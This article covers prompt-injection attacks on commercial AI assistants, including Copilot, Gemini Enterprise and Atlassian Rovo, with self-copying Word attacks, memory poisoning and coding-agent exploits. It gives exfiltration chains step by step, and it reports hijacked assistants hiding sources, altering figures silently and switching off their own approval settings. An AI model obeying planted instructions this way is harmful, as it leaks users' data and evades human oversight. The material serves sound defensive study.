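The browser blocked the request because the attacker's server was not on Copilot's list of approved sites. Aim Labs searched the list for a site that would fetch outside content. A SharePoint service would do so, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The researchers then found a Microsoft Teams service that did the same without an invitation, so the attack no longer required any action by the victim.

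Copilot normally lists the documents it used for an answer, which could have led a suspicious user to the email. But the instructions in the email made Copilot leave the email off that list.

Gruss, of Aim Security, told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft's attempts to block the attack failed because "AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big". This explains the classifier's failure and the missing reference to the email well enough. But the link filter and the list of approved sites are conventional software. The filter's programmers had overlooked a notation, and the list included a site that would contact any address. Programmers can correct such mistakes completely, unlike a model's tendency to follow planted instructions.

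Anything in Copilot's context window could have leaked. Ravia lists the chat history, details such as the names of the user and the organisation, and whatever Copilot had fetched from the user's mailbox, OneDrive, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. The attacker didn't need to know what any of this contained, because the instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive item, which language models are good at.

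Ravia calls the flaw an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy.

#### How serious it was

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5 (high). GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists the judgments behind each score. Microsoft and the NVD agreed that an attacker could strike over the internet, without an account or any action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality would be high. Microsoft also judged that the attack crossed from one protected system into another and could alter data to a small extent. The NVD accepted neither point, so the scores differ because of these two classifications, not because of a dispute over how the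 attack worked.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft did some initial repair work in the spring and deployed a full fix on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to install anything. The advisory followed on 11 June. Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that would have protected customers before the fix.

Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also listed exploitation of it as "none" on 14 June 2025.

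In their case study, Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that the product was real, not that anyone was attacked. Researchers had already found many data leaks in commercial assistants, and Willison's list of cases starts in April 2023. Ravia makes a narrower and more convincing claim. He writes that in earlier demonstrations, either the user had to direct the chatbot to the hostile material or the attacker could extract only very limited data, whereas EchoLeak had neither limitation.

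### SearchLeak, a leak by link

A year later, the security company Varonis got data out of the same product, this time through its search page. *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which used the flaw CVE-2026-42824.

The address of that page can include a search query, so a link can open the page with a search already entered. Copilot treated the query as instructions as well as search terms. If an employee clicked an attacker's link, a genuine Microsoft page opened under the employee's account, and Copilot immediately began following the attacker's instructions.

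This attack falls between direct and indirect injection. An outsider wrote the text, but the application presented it to the model as the user's own request. Even a model that never mistook a web page for its user would have obeyed, so the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured played no part. Web developers have long dealt with a similar fault, cross-site request forgery, in which a link or a page makes someone's logged-in browser do something they did not intend.

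The remaining steps used familiar web flaws. Microsoft's safeguard turned any formatting code in Copilot's output into plain text, but only once the answer was complete. Copilot displays an answer while still writing it, so the browser requested the image in the unfinished answer before the safeguard took effect. Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first.

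The content security policy would still have blocked a request to the attacker's server. But it allowed requests to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose image search would fetch a picture from any address it received. Bing passed on the stolen text, as the Teams service had in EchoLeak. The list of approved sites that Ravia published with EchoLeak had also included Bing, so the danger of that list was publicly known a year before SearchLeak.

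Varonis stresses that the attack needed all of these flaws. Without the link, the attacker couldn't have put an image into the answer. The formatting safeguard would have neutralised the image if it had acted sooner, and the browser would have blocked the request if Bing hadn't relayed it. Fixing any one flaw would have stopped this attack, but any left unrepaired could still be used in another attack.

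In the demonstration, Copilot found an email and sent out its subject line. Leaking even a subject line can be serious, because subject lines often contain security codes for other services. Varonis says an attacker could also have obtained email text, meeting details, and files from SharePoint and OneDrive.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory of 4 June, rates SearchLeak "critical" on Microsoft's own scale but gives it a CVSS score of only 6.5, which counts as medium. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) reports that the NVD scored it higher, at 7.5. Microsoft's breakdown of the 6.5 is identical to the NVD's breakdown of EchoLeak's 7.5 except that SearchLeak requires a click by the user, which lowers the score by one point.

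Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when it published the advisory. It reported no exploitation and did not ask customers to do anything. Varonis does not say when it told Microsoft about the flaw, so how long the fix took is unknown.

### CoSnitch and the consumer version of Copilot

Users of Microsoft's consumer assistant, Copilot Personal, can connect it to Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar. Varonis' *CoSnitch*, published on 18 August 2026, showed that a flaw, CVE-2026-24301, let one click send data from those accounts to an attacker.

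The attack again began with a link that carried a prompt. Normally such a link only filled in the text box, and the user still had to press Enter. But an undocumented setting made Copilot run the prompt as soon as the page loaded, and Copilot would finish running it even if the victim closed the page immediately. The researchers learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why a link couldn't run a prompt automatically. Its answers described the setting and the protections that supposedly disabled it. Chatbots are often wrong about their own software, but the setting worked when the researchers tried it.

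CoSnitch used Copilot's ability to open and summarise web pages, so it didn't need an image. The injected prompt made Copilot open an address that contained the stolen data. Copilot sent the request itself, so a browser's list of approved sites didn't apply. Varonis adds that, on the network, the request looked like any other Copilot makes to fetch a page.

In one test, Copilot found the sender of the latest email in a connected Gmail inbox and sent the sender's address to an outside server. In another, it retrieved the full text of an email that contained a password. Gmail had no flaw here, and neither did the system by which users grant access to it. The user had given Copilot permission to read the mail, and a stranger's link could make use of that permission. A mistake in one company's assistant thus exposed data in another company's service. (Varonis also reported that a web page could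 plant instructions in Copilot's persistent memory.)

The enterprise version of Copilot was not affected, according to the security news site Breached.Company. This fits Microsoft's advisory, which lists only "Copilot Web" as affected. Varonis nevertheless writes about data leaking from enterprises. Both can be right, since an employee who connects a work account to a personal assistant takes company data outside the enterprise product.

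Microsoft gave CoSnitch a CVSS score of 8.8, well above SearchLeak's 6.5, although both need a click and both appear in its advisories as information disclosure. CoSnitch scored higher because Microsoft judged that it could also seriously damage the integrity and availability of data. The advisory gives no reasons. CoSnitch's ability to write to a user's memory might explain the integrity rating, but the availability rating is harder to explain.

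Varonis had reported the flaw in December 2025, about eight months before it was fixed. Microsoft lists the flaw as unexploited, and Varonis saw no sign of an attack. Microsoft's advisory credits three people, including one at Varonis and one at Microsoft. If they found the flaw separately, an attacker could also have found it during those eight months.

### The same pattern at Google and Atlassian

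#### GeminiJack

Noma Security found a similar flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for businesses, and named it GeminiJack. Noma had earlier seen the flaw in Vertex AI Search, a Google product for building search tools, as Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* reports.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describes an attack that began with hidden instructions in a Google document, a calendar event or an email. When an employee ran a routine search, Gemini retrieved the instructions and followed them. It searched the company's data for sensitive terms and put what it found into the address of an image on the attacker's server. The employee's browser then sent that data to the attacker when it requested the image.

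The data the attack could reach depended on which sources an administrator had already allowed Gemini to search. Gemini can search those sources for any query, so an employee's question about a holiday schedule could have triggered a search of documents on an unrelated subject.

Noma found the flaw in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day. Google confirmed in August that it had received the report. By the time Noma published its findings on 8 December, Google had changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search work with their search systems and had separated the two products. Separating them limits how far a flaw in one can spread to the other, but would not by itself stop a model from following instructions in a document.

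#### Two ways into Rovo

In August 2026, two security companies published separate ways of making Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, leak data. Rovo works across Atlassian's Jira, which companies use to track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep shared documents. It can also read connected services such as Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Atlassian offers connectors to more than 50 platforms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*.

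PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published on 5 August, describes an attack that begins when a user uploads a file containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as the user asked, but then adds the contents of tickets and documents to an address on the attacker's server and opens it without asking for approval. A user who came back to the chat later would see the suggested changes to the tickets but no evidence of the theft.

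The attack worked even when an organisation had switched off web search for Rovo, because Rovo could still open web pages. An administrator could easily have assumed that the setting cut Rovo off from the internet. PromptArmor attributes the flaw to the lack of any check on addresses that Rovo has put together itself. Such a check would make sense because an address containing stolen text has to be new, whereas the address of a page that a user has named or a search has found usually existed before the conversation.

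PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May and received a case number two days later. It asked again on 4 June and 29 July, heard nothing more, and published while the attack still worked. The Hacker News (2026) could not confirm a fix as of 8 August, and it notes that PromptArmor is the only source for the finding about the web search setting.

In the other attack, described in Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), one click on a link loaded an attacker's instructions into Rovo within the victim's session. Rovo found information the victim could open, wrote it into the address of an image on an outside server, and requested the image. The researchers extracted an API key, a kind of password for software, from Confluence. They also tested the method on Jira and on data Rovo reached through connectors to SharePoint and Outlook.

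Atlassian fixed this flaw on its servers on 8 July and paid a $6,000 reward, according to the record on Bugcrowd, a platform where researchers report flaws to companies. The Hacker News notes that neither company's disclosure shows whether the July fix addressed the route through uploaded files.

The same kind of attack was demonstrated against Atlassian a year earlier, in June 2025. Willison, in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, describes it as a classic case of the lethal trifecta. An outsider submitted a support ticket with hidden instructions, and an employee's assistant read the ticket through Atlassian's MCP server and followed them using the employee's access. The stolen data could leave through the ticket itself, which the outsider could read, so blocking all images, links and web requests would not have prevented the leak.

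### Zero-click and one-click attacks compared

| Flaw | Entry point | What the victim does | Data within reach | Exit | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Mail, files, Teams chats and Copilot chat history | Image, relayed by a Teams service | About 4 months |
| SearchLeak | Link to a Microsoft page | Clicks | Mail, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files | Image, relayed by Bing | Unknown; fixed by 4 June 2026 |
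| CoSnitch | Link to a Microsoft page | Clicks | Connected Gmail, Google Drive, Calendar and OneDrive; Copilot chat history | Page opened by Copilot | About 8 months |
| GeminiJack | Document, calendar event or email | Runs an ordinary search | Gmail, Calendar, Docs and other sources the company has connected | Image | Less than 6 months |
| Rovo, by file | Uploaded file | Uploads the file and makes an ordinary request | Jira, Confluence and connected services | Page opened by Rovo | No confirmed fix by 8 August 2026, 77 days after the report |
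| Rovo, by link | Link to a Rovo page | Clicks | Jira, Confluence and connected services | Image requested by Rovo | Unknown; fixed on 8 July 2026 |

The column for data within reach shows what each assistant could have read, which is more than the researchers took. SearchLeak's demonstration leaked a subject line, and one of CoSnitch's leaked an email address. The larger claims are still reasonable, because the assistant used the same search and permissions to find a subject line as it would have used to find a salary list. The attacks could reach only data that the victim could already open but, as The Hacker News observes of Rovo, they let that data leave without the victim choosing to send it.

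Researchers who discover these attacks use the term "zero-click" loosely. Neither EchoLeak nor GeminiJack did anything until an employee asked the assistant a question. According to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, Noma calls GeminiJack zero-click because a routine search is enough to trigger it. That is fair, since someone who has an assistant will sooner or later use it. PromptArmor also calls its attack on Rovo zero-click, but The Hacker News rejects the label because the victim has to obtain the attacker's file and upload it. PromptArmor does say that the hidden instructions could arrive in other ways, such as a support ticket, and an attack of that kind would deserve the name.

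An attack that requires a click gets a lower CVSS score because the victim has a chance to avoid it. People learn to check whether a link leads to a site they trust, but these links were harder to avoid because they led to genuine pages on the vendors' own sites. Email filters that look for suspicious sites were unlikely to stop them for the same reason. Varonis advises users to look out for links to Microsoft 365 with long, encoded queries, but few office workers read that part of an address.

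The click also has advantages for the attacker. A hostile email has to get past a classifier, and it works only if the user later asks something that makes the assistant retrieve it. A link starts the attack as soon as the victim clicks, and the model receives the attacker's text as a request from its user. But vendors can fix a link flaw more thoroughly, by requiring the user to read the prompt and press Enter before anything happens. Copilot Personal was supposed to do this before the researchers found the undocumented setting. Email and documents have no equally simple fix, because an office assistant has to read them.

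## How injected instructions alter documents, enter memory and copy themselves

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both needed a way to send data out, so Microsoft could stop the thefts by blocking that route. Blocking it doesn't prevent a hijacked assistant from putting a wrong figure in a report or saving a note that changes its answers a month later.

Security engineers call corrupting a document a loss of integrity, meaning the data is no longer correct, and a leak a loss of confidentiality. An attacker who corrupts a document gains nothing until somebody relies on it, and usually can't tell whether the attack worked, so corruption is better suited to sabotage or fraud than to theft. It can also be harder to notice than a leak, because a leak produces a request to a strange address, while a wrong number in a draft looks like any other number. Someone who spots the error may blame the model, since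 language models make many mistakes without being attacked.

Måløy found a flaw of this kind in Copilot in Outlook, CVE-2026-55145. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, hidden instructions in an outsider's email could change the meeting times in Copilot's summary of the day. A person who trusted the summary would turn up at the wrong hour, even if the calendar itself was right. In another test, a forged tool result made Copilot report that the organisation was under cyberattack. Ye and colleagues tested a similar attack, using forged reasoning instead of a forged tool result. The Outlook flaw could also leak data by inserting internal material into a reply to the attacker. Microsoft's fix works only where a company has enabled the flag for external senders in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service.

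### A Word document that copies its own instructions

On 28 July 2026, Måløy published an attack on Copilot for Word that corrupts a document and spreads to other documents. The attacker writes instructions in a Word file in eight-point white text on a white background, so a person sees only blank space. Copilot removes the colour and size before it passes the text to the model, so the model receives the instructions as ordinary words.

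The hostile file can enter the context window when the user attaches it as source material for a draft. According to TechRadar, Copilot may also pick up the file by itself in a mode called Work IQ, which searches the user's OneDrive for relevant files. The attacker needs a way to get a file to the victim but doesn't need access to the victim's account.

The hidden text in the demonstration contained two instructions. One was to halve every financial figure in the quarterly report Copilot was drafting. The other was to copy the hidden text into the new report and conceal it there, supposedly to track sources and keep the document readable, which could plausibly be requirements in a company's own template. Copilot followed both instructions without mentioning either to the user.

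Halving every figure in a report does damage that is hard to notice. The columns still add up, and profit margins and growth rates stay the same, so a reader who checks only for internal consistency will find nothing wrong. Readers will catch the error only if they compare the report with the accounts or already know roughly how large the business is.

Måløy gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised. The employee uses it to draft a financial report with Copilot, which changes the figures and adds the hidden text to the report. When a colleague later uses that report as a source for another one, the same thing happens. Each new report carries the instructions, so the attack no longer depends on the website or the original file.

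Måløy advises people to treat outside documents as untrusted when they use them with Copilot, but this protects them less after the first step, when the dangerous file is an internal report with a colleague's name on it. He therefore also advises them to review every attachment before they start, and to check what Copilot has written before they share or reuse it. This is sensible advice, although The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* remarks that checking everything the assistant touches is close to doing the work yourself.

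#### What the attack needs

Smith points out in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* that nobody has shown that a person can trigger the attack just by receiving, previewing or opening the file. The hidden text does nothing until Copilot processes it. It spreads further only through another drafting or editing step with an infected file in the context window. An infected report that nobody uses as a source doesn't spread the attack, though its figures are still wrong.

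If the same instruction ran on a figure that Copilot had already halved, it would leave a quarter of the true amount, and a third pass would leave an eighth. In a long chain of this particular attack, the error would probably become obvious.

Måløy withheld the exact wording from the public, so outside researchers can't repeat his test directly. Microsoft had the wording, videos and steps to reproduce the attack, and confirmed the behaviour. Smith found no public evidence that anyone has used the attack against a real organisation.

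Checking a Word file for hidden text by hand is possible but awkward. Word's Document Inspector finds text in the "Hidden" font style, but Smith notes that it misses white text on a white background. A user can reveal white text by making a copy of the document and setting all the text in it to the automatic font colour. Invisible text doesn't prove an attack, since templates and formatting mistakes also leave it behind.

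Microsoft could remove this disguise by stripping invisible text before the model reads the file. That would be worth doing, but it would only block the easiest way to hide instructions. EchoLeak's instructions were in plain view, and few people read every page of a long document before asking an assistant to summarise it.

### Two fixes in 144 days

Måløy first told Microsoft that he would wait 90 days before publishing. The two sides extended the period twice.

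| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour and begins work on a fix |
| 3 April | The first fix arrives with a new feature, "Edit with Copilot" |
| 9 April | Måløy finds that his original wording no longer works, but new wording that manipulates financial figures does |
| 10 April | Microsoft opens a second case |
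| 8 June | Måløy moves publication to 15 July at Microsoft's request |
| 14 July | As a second fix, Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduces the attack, including the copying, with GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Måløy publishes, with the attack still working |

The first fix took four weeks, and a reworded attack got past it six days later, as David C's warning about forbidden phrases would suggest. The second fix relied on a better model. A model upgrade can lower the success rate of injections in general, as the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 suggests, but Måløy needed only one version of the attack that worked. His test on 15 July used an even newer model than the one Microsoft had chosen for the fix.

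After that, Måløy offered another two weeks for a third attempt, according to TechRadar. The attack still worked on the day he published.

Microsoft seemed to contradict this when it told the news site The Register, "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher." Måløy wrote that "no robust mitigation for the broader vulnerability class is available" and that the attack had worked with all of Microsoft's current protections in place. According to CyberInsider (2026), Microsoft's changes blocked Måløy's original prompts and dealt with two earlier flaws he had reported, in Outlook and in Copilot's memory, but modified prompts continued to work in Word.

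Microsoft's sentence is defensible if "the findings" means the particular prompts it received. But a customer could easily take it to mean that Copilot for Word no longer follows and copies hidden instructions, which was false when Måløy published. In the rest of the statement, Microsoft is more cautious and asks customers to treat content from unknown sources with care and to review AI-generated text before sharing it. Måløy recommends much the same precautions.

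Måløy published the attack while it still worked, arguing that organisations can't reduce a risk they don't know about and that silence would have given them no extra protection. He described the mechanism but withheld the wording. That seems a reasonable compromise, although a determined attacker can learn where to look from the description alone. Microsoft does not appear to have announced a fix for the whole class of attacks since then. In the week of the disclosure, it confirmed that it would launch a Copilot "super app" later in the year.

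### Morris II and the claim to be first

The day after the disclosure, Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, compared the attack with older white-text tricks, such as those in job applications. He called it the first he had seen that "deliberately copies instructions to self-replicate itself". Måløy writes more cautiously that, to his knowledge, it is among the first public demonstrations of such copying through documents in a mainstream commercial office suite, and he credits an earlier worm, Morris II.

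*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes Morris II, a worm named after the one that spread across the early internet in 1988. Morris II attacks email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). These assistants keep past messages in a searchable store. When an assistant writes a new email, its software finds the stored messages most similar to the current one and adds them to the context window.

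The attacker puts instructions in one email, and the recipient's assistant stores it. Later, the assistant retrieves the email while drafting a message to someone else. It follows the instructions, collecting private details from the other retrieved emails and adding them to the draft with a copy of the instructions. The next recipient's assistant stores that message and can repeat the process. The private details go to the victim's own correspondents, so the result may be embarrassment more than theft.

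Copying is the essential property. Let *w* be the instructions and *G*(*x*) the text that the model produces from an input *x*. The attack keeps going only if

*x* contains *w* ⇒ *G*(*x*) contains *w*.

If this holds every time, the instructions survive any number of hops, because each output becomes part of the next input. With real models, it holds only sometimes. In the tests, the worm compromised a new assistant about once in every five emails the model generated.

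Cohen and colleagues assumed an attacker who could only send an email and didn't know which model the victim used. They avoided commercial products because they didn't want to release a worm. Instead, they worked entirely in a laboratory, with an assistant they had built and real emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose correspondence became public.

They also built a defence, the Virtual Donkey, which relies on the fact that the worm must copy itself to spread. It compares what goes into the model with what comes out and raises an alarm if the two are too similar. In their tests it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. At that rate, a company whose assistants write 10,000 emails a day would get about 150 false alarms. The defence might work less well in Word, because a report based on a source document is supposed to repeat some of it. The check would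 have to distinguish a long quotation from a copied instruction.

The Word attack is therefore not "first" in the broadest sense, because Morris II came before it. In *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, Schneier quoted an abstract of the 2024 paper that called Morris II "the first worm designed to target GenAI ecosystems", though Greshake and colleagues had described instructions that copy themselves a year earlier. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes a later demonstration, Prompt Infection, in which Lee and Tiwari made instructions pass between agents that message each other. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) cites ClawWorm, a self-spreading attack on agents from March 2026, the same month Måløy first reported his findings to Microsoft.

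Cohen and colleagues showed that injected instructions could copy themselves in an assistant the researchers controlled, which left open whether a commercial product would stop the copying. Måløy then demonstrated it in a commercial product with the vendor's protections running. Microsoft has more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, according to The Next Web, so the Word result matters more to ordinary office workers than who showed the copying first.

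### How far the instructions could spread

"Worm" may be too strong a word for the attack on Word. A classic computer worm, such as the one from 1988, spreads from machine to machine by itself. Måløy's instructions spread only when somebody drafts or edits with Copilot, which makes them more like a virus that stays inactive in a file until someone uses it, though they are not a virus in the usual sense because they contain no program code. Even Morris II, which its paper's title describes as "zero-click", depends partly on users, because one of its two ways of spreading begins when a user has the assistant draft a new email.

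Whether self-copying instructions die out or multiply depends on how many new carriers each carrier produces on average. Suppose people use an infected file as a source for *k* Copilot drafts, and the instructions copy themselves with probability *q* each time. The average number of new carriers is then

*R* = *kq*.

If people reuse each infected file three times and the copying works one time in five, each infected file produces an average of 0.6 new ones, so *R* is 0.6. A hundred infected files lead to 60 more, then 36, then about 22, and the outbreak fades after roughly 150 new files. If the copying works half the time, *R* is 1.5, and the hundred files lead to 150 more, then 225. Growth eventually slows because fewer uninfected files remain, but by then a company could have many files to correct.

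These numbers are invented, and the real *k* must vary a lot between offices and kinds of document. Few people draft anything from an old meeting agenda, but a quarterly report is often the starting point for the next one, so the most important documents may also spread the instructions best. At Morris II's rate of one in five, an assistant that wrote more than five emails with the attacker's message in its context window would pass the worm on more than once, on average, provided that the recipients used vulnerable assistants and didn't already have the worm.

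A single average infection rate can also hide how an attack spreads between groups of agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives an example with two classes of agent and assumed infection rates. Within each class, an infected agent infects fewer than one other on average, so the attack would die out if the classes never communicated. But the classes also infect each other, so infections grow by a factor of 1.092 per generation, and 100 become about 240 after ten generations. Isolating the agents and limiting what they store lowers the factor to 0.381, which reduces 100 infections to five or six after three generations.

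The calculation suggests that a company can stop an outbreak without blocking every copy, as long as it pushes the average below one, for example by keeping unchecked drafts out of the folders that Copilot searches. This would do little to help the first person whose report went wrong.

Cleaning up means finding every document derived from the original file. Smith recommends recording which sources and prompts produced each document, and restoring an earlier good version because deleting the hidden line leaves the altered figures in place. Måløy suggests that Copilot attach this history to the documents it writes. TechRadar notes that such a record would let a company trace an injection but wouldn't prevent one.

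### How one conversation can steer later ones

Instructions can also persist in the assistant's memory. Many assistants now save short notes about their users, such as a preference for brief answers or the name of a current project. The model saves a note by calling a tool, and the application puts relevant notes into the context window in later conversations, so the user doesn't have to repeat the information and may well forget that the assistant has it.

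Through an assistant's memory, a single hostile document can affect all of a user's later work. An injection in the document makes the model save a false fact or an instruction. The next conversation doesn't include the document, but the saved note is loaded into it. Unless the software also stored where the note came from, the model has little reason to treat it differently from something the user asked it to save.

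Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this against Microsoft 365 Copilot at the DEF CON conference in Singapore in 2026, after Microsoft had fixed the flaws (CVE-2026-24299). *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, his written version of the talk on Embrace The Red, reports that a document could make Copilot save invented details about its user without asking. In one test, the planted note made Copilot answer English questions in Mandarin in later conversations. The only sign of the change was a small line of text, "Memory updated".

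An injection could also delete notes, which an attacker might do to hide earlier tampering or to erase what the user had taught the assistant. Microsoft had turned the memory feature on by default for its business customers, so employees were exposed without having chosen to use it.

The most serious demonstration used Copilot's memory to leak secrets. The victim asked Copilot to summarise what looked like a biography of Albert Einstein and received a normal summary. After the victim's next reply, Copilot saved a hidden instruction from the document as a note in its memory. From then on, whenever the victim entered a password or security code in a conversation, Copilot displayed a preview that made the browser send it to an outside server. After the victim had used the document once, the leak could repeat, even with secrets created after the attacker wrote the file.

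Copilot saved the note one message after it read the document. Rehberger calls this technique delayed tool invocation. It can help an attack get past safeguards because the assistant acts after the user approves of a summary, which seems like an ordinary exchange, instead of right after it reads the document that planted the instruction.

Rehberger first reported the leak through the preview on 16 October 2025. Microsoft said it had fixed the memory flaws in December, and it finished repairing the preview on 5 March 2026, 140 days after the first report. Embrace The Red suggests that the memory fix is probably further model training and filters on incoming content, which would make planting a note harder but not impossible. The fault in the preview was more conventional, because it let the browser load fonts from other people's servers.

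#### Why a new password does not help

People who suspect their account has been broken into are usually told to change their password and log out of every device. This works against an intruder who knows the password or has an open session, but after a memory attack there may be no such intruder. The injected note is stored in the victim's own account, and the assistant loads it when the victim logs in, even with a new password.

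CoSnitch, the flaw in Copilot Personal, also let a web page plant instructions in memory when a user asked Copilot to summarise the page. PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)* reports that these instructions could survive changing the password, ending all sessions and re-enrolling a device. Only deleting the note from memory removed them. Rehberger's planted notes also kept affecting conversations until somebody deleted them. A patch can therefore stop new attacks but leave old notes in place, unless the vendor searches for them.

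In June 2026 Måløy disclosed that a web page could use Copilot's summary feature to save an unwanted note. According to iTnews, the note carried over between the victim's web and work sessions until someone deleted it, and Microsoft has since fixed the flaw for all customers. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint in which an agent stores hidden web text as a fact and relies on it in an unrelated task weeks later. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies had tried to exploit the same weakness to plant recommendations of their own products.

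#### Finding the cause weeks later

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, think "prompt injection" is too narrow a name for attacks that persist in this way. They propose "promptware", for prompts that behave like malware, and divide an attack into seven stages. Injection is the first, and later stages include persistence, through memory or a searchable store, and movement to other users or systems. They reviewed 36 studies and incidents and concluded that attacks on working products had gone from involving three of these stages to five over three years.

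The new name can wrongly suggest that antivirus software might catch a sentence in a document. But the division into stages is useful for deciding what to do after an attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis* distinguishes an injection that lasts for one conversation from an implant that stays in memory, and notes that one person may plant an instruction and another may trigger it later. Deleting the triggering email does not remove the implant from memory. A company that finds the hostile document first still needs to find out which employees' assistants saved something from it.

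In a June post on the security of AI memory, Microsoft (2026) acknowledged that investigations are harder when the harm happens outside the conversation that caused it. The post describes filters that remove suspected injections before Copilot saves a note, and a check that compares each explicit request to save with what the user wanted. Microsoft also recommends that ordinary software control access to memory, because "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary".

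Rehberger had complained that companies couldn't see when a note changed. On 13 April 2026, Microsoft's documentation still stated that memory actions left no entries in the audit log, which administrators use to investigate incidents. By June, Microsoft reported that Copilot recorded memory updates in that log. An investigator can use an entry's timestamp to look for the document the employee was using when the note appeared. Microsoft's stated goal is a complete trail from the source content to the note, and from the note to the answers it influenced.

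## What an injected instruction can do when the assistant runs code or acts alone

Måløy and Rehberger attacked Copilot through tools that Microsoft had built for particular jobs, such as drafting a report or saving a note. They could make Copilot misuse those tools but couldn't give it new ones. Many agents now write and run their own programs, which largely removes that limit. These agents also often work for long stretches while the user does something else.

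### Why running code gives an attacker more

A defender can list everything an assistant with three tools can do. If the tools search a mailbox, read a calendar and save notes, a hijacked assistant may combine them in harmful ways, but it can't delete a folder or install a program. An agent with a command line, the text interface that programmers use to control a computer, can do all of these things with a single tool. Nobody can list all its possible actions, because the model can write a new command for each situation. The attacker doesn't need to know the commands, since the model can often work them out from a description of the desired result.

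Injected commands usually run with the user's access. *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* (Borah, 2026) describes Anthropic's agent for office work as a program on the employee's machine that reads files, runs commands and browses the web with the employee's logged-in cookies. These cookies show websites that the employee has already logged in, so the agent can act on those sites without a password. A programmer's computer often also holds API keys for the company's code and servers. An attacker who copies a key can use it from another computer until somebody cancels it, which may be long after the agent has finished its task.

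Rehberger calls the most harmful pattern the "AI Kill Chain". Willison (2025) explains in *The Summer of Johann* that a prompt injection turns the agent into a confused deputy, which then calls tools automatically. If the agent has to ask before each command, a person can still stop the attack at the last step. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin thinks this human check is still necessary. The Stack reported that the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4 resisted attacks best in Stepankin's tests but could still be tricked reliably.

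Some agents run with nobody present to approve their actions. For example, some software companies now run coding agents on continuous integration servers, which automatically test and build code when someone proposes a change. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows no approval dialog when it runs on such a server through Anthropic's official GitHub tool. In an automated set-up, a stranger's message may be enough to start the agent.

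At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security demonstrated the danger of injected instructions to coding agents. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that he stole secrets from the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which were running their own agents in the default configuration. In Anthropic's case, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, text in a GitHub issue led to code execution. Meged could then read any file and steal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's API. Anthropic issued several patches before it assigned the flaw an identifier, CVE-2026-54316. Other organisations that use the vendors' default configurations could have the same weakness.

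Flaws of this kind were already common a year earlier. In the first half of August 2025, Rehberger published a report every day on a different weakness in AI tools, including Codex, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. Willison was alarmed by how many vendors had not fixed the flaws after 90 or 120 days. Fixing most of the neglected ones seemed likely to make the tools much less useful. Few programmers would want a coding agent that can't run commands or download software, even though it would be safer.

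### Coding agents on a programmer's computer

In GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, injected text could lead the agent to loosen its own approval setting and then run commands without asking. Approval prompts protect very little if the agent can switch them off. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* says that Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025 and that Microsoft, which was already tracking it, fixed it in that August's security updates. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the public record, gives it a CVSS score of 7.8 (high). Several of Rehberger's other reports that month also involved agents that could change their own settings.

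#### Codex and the value of a stolen key

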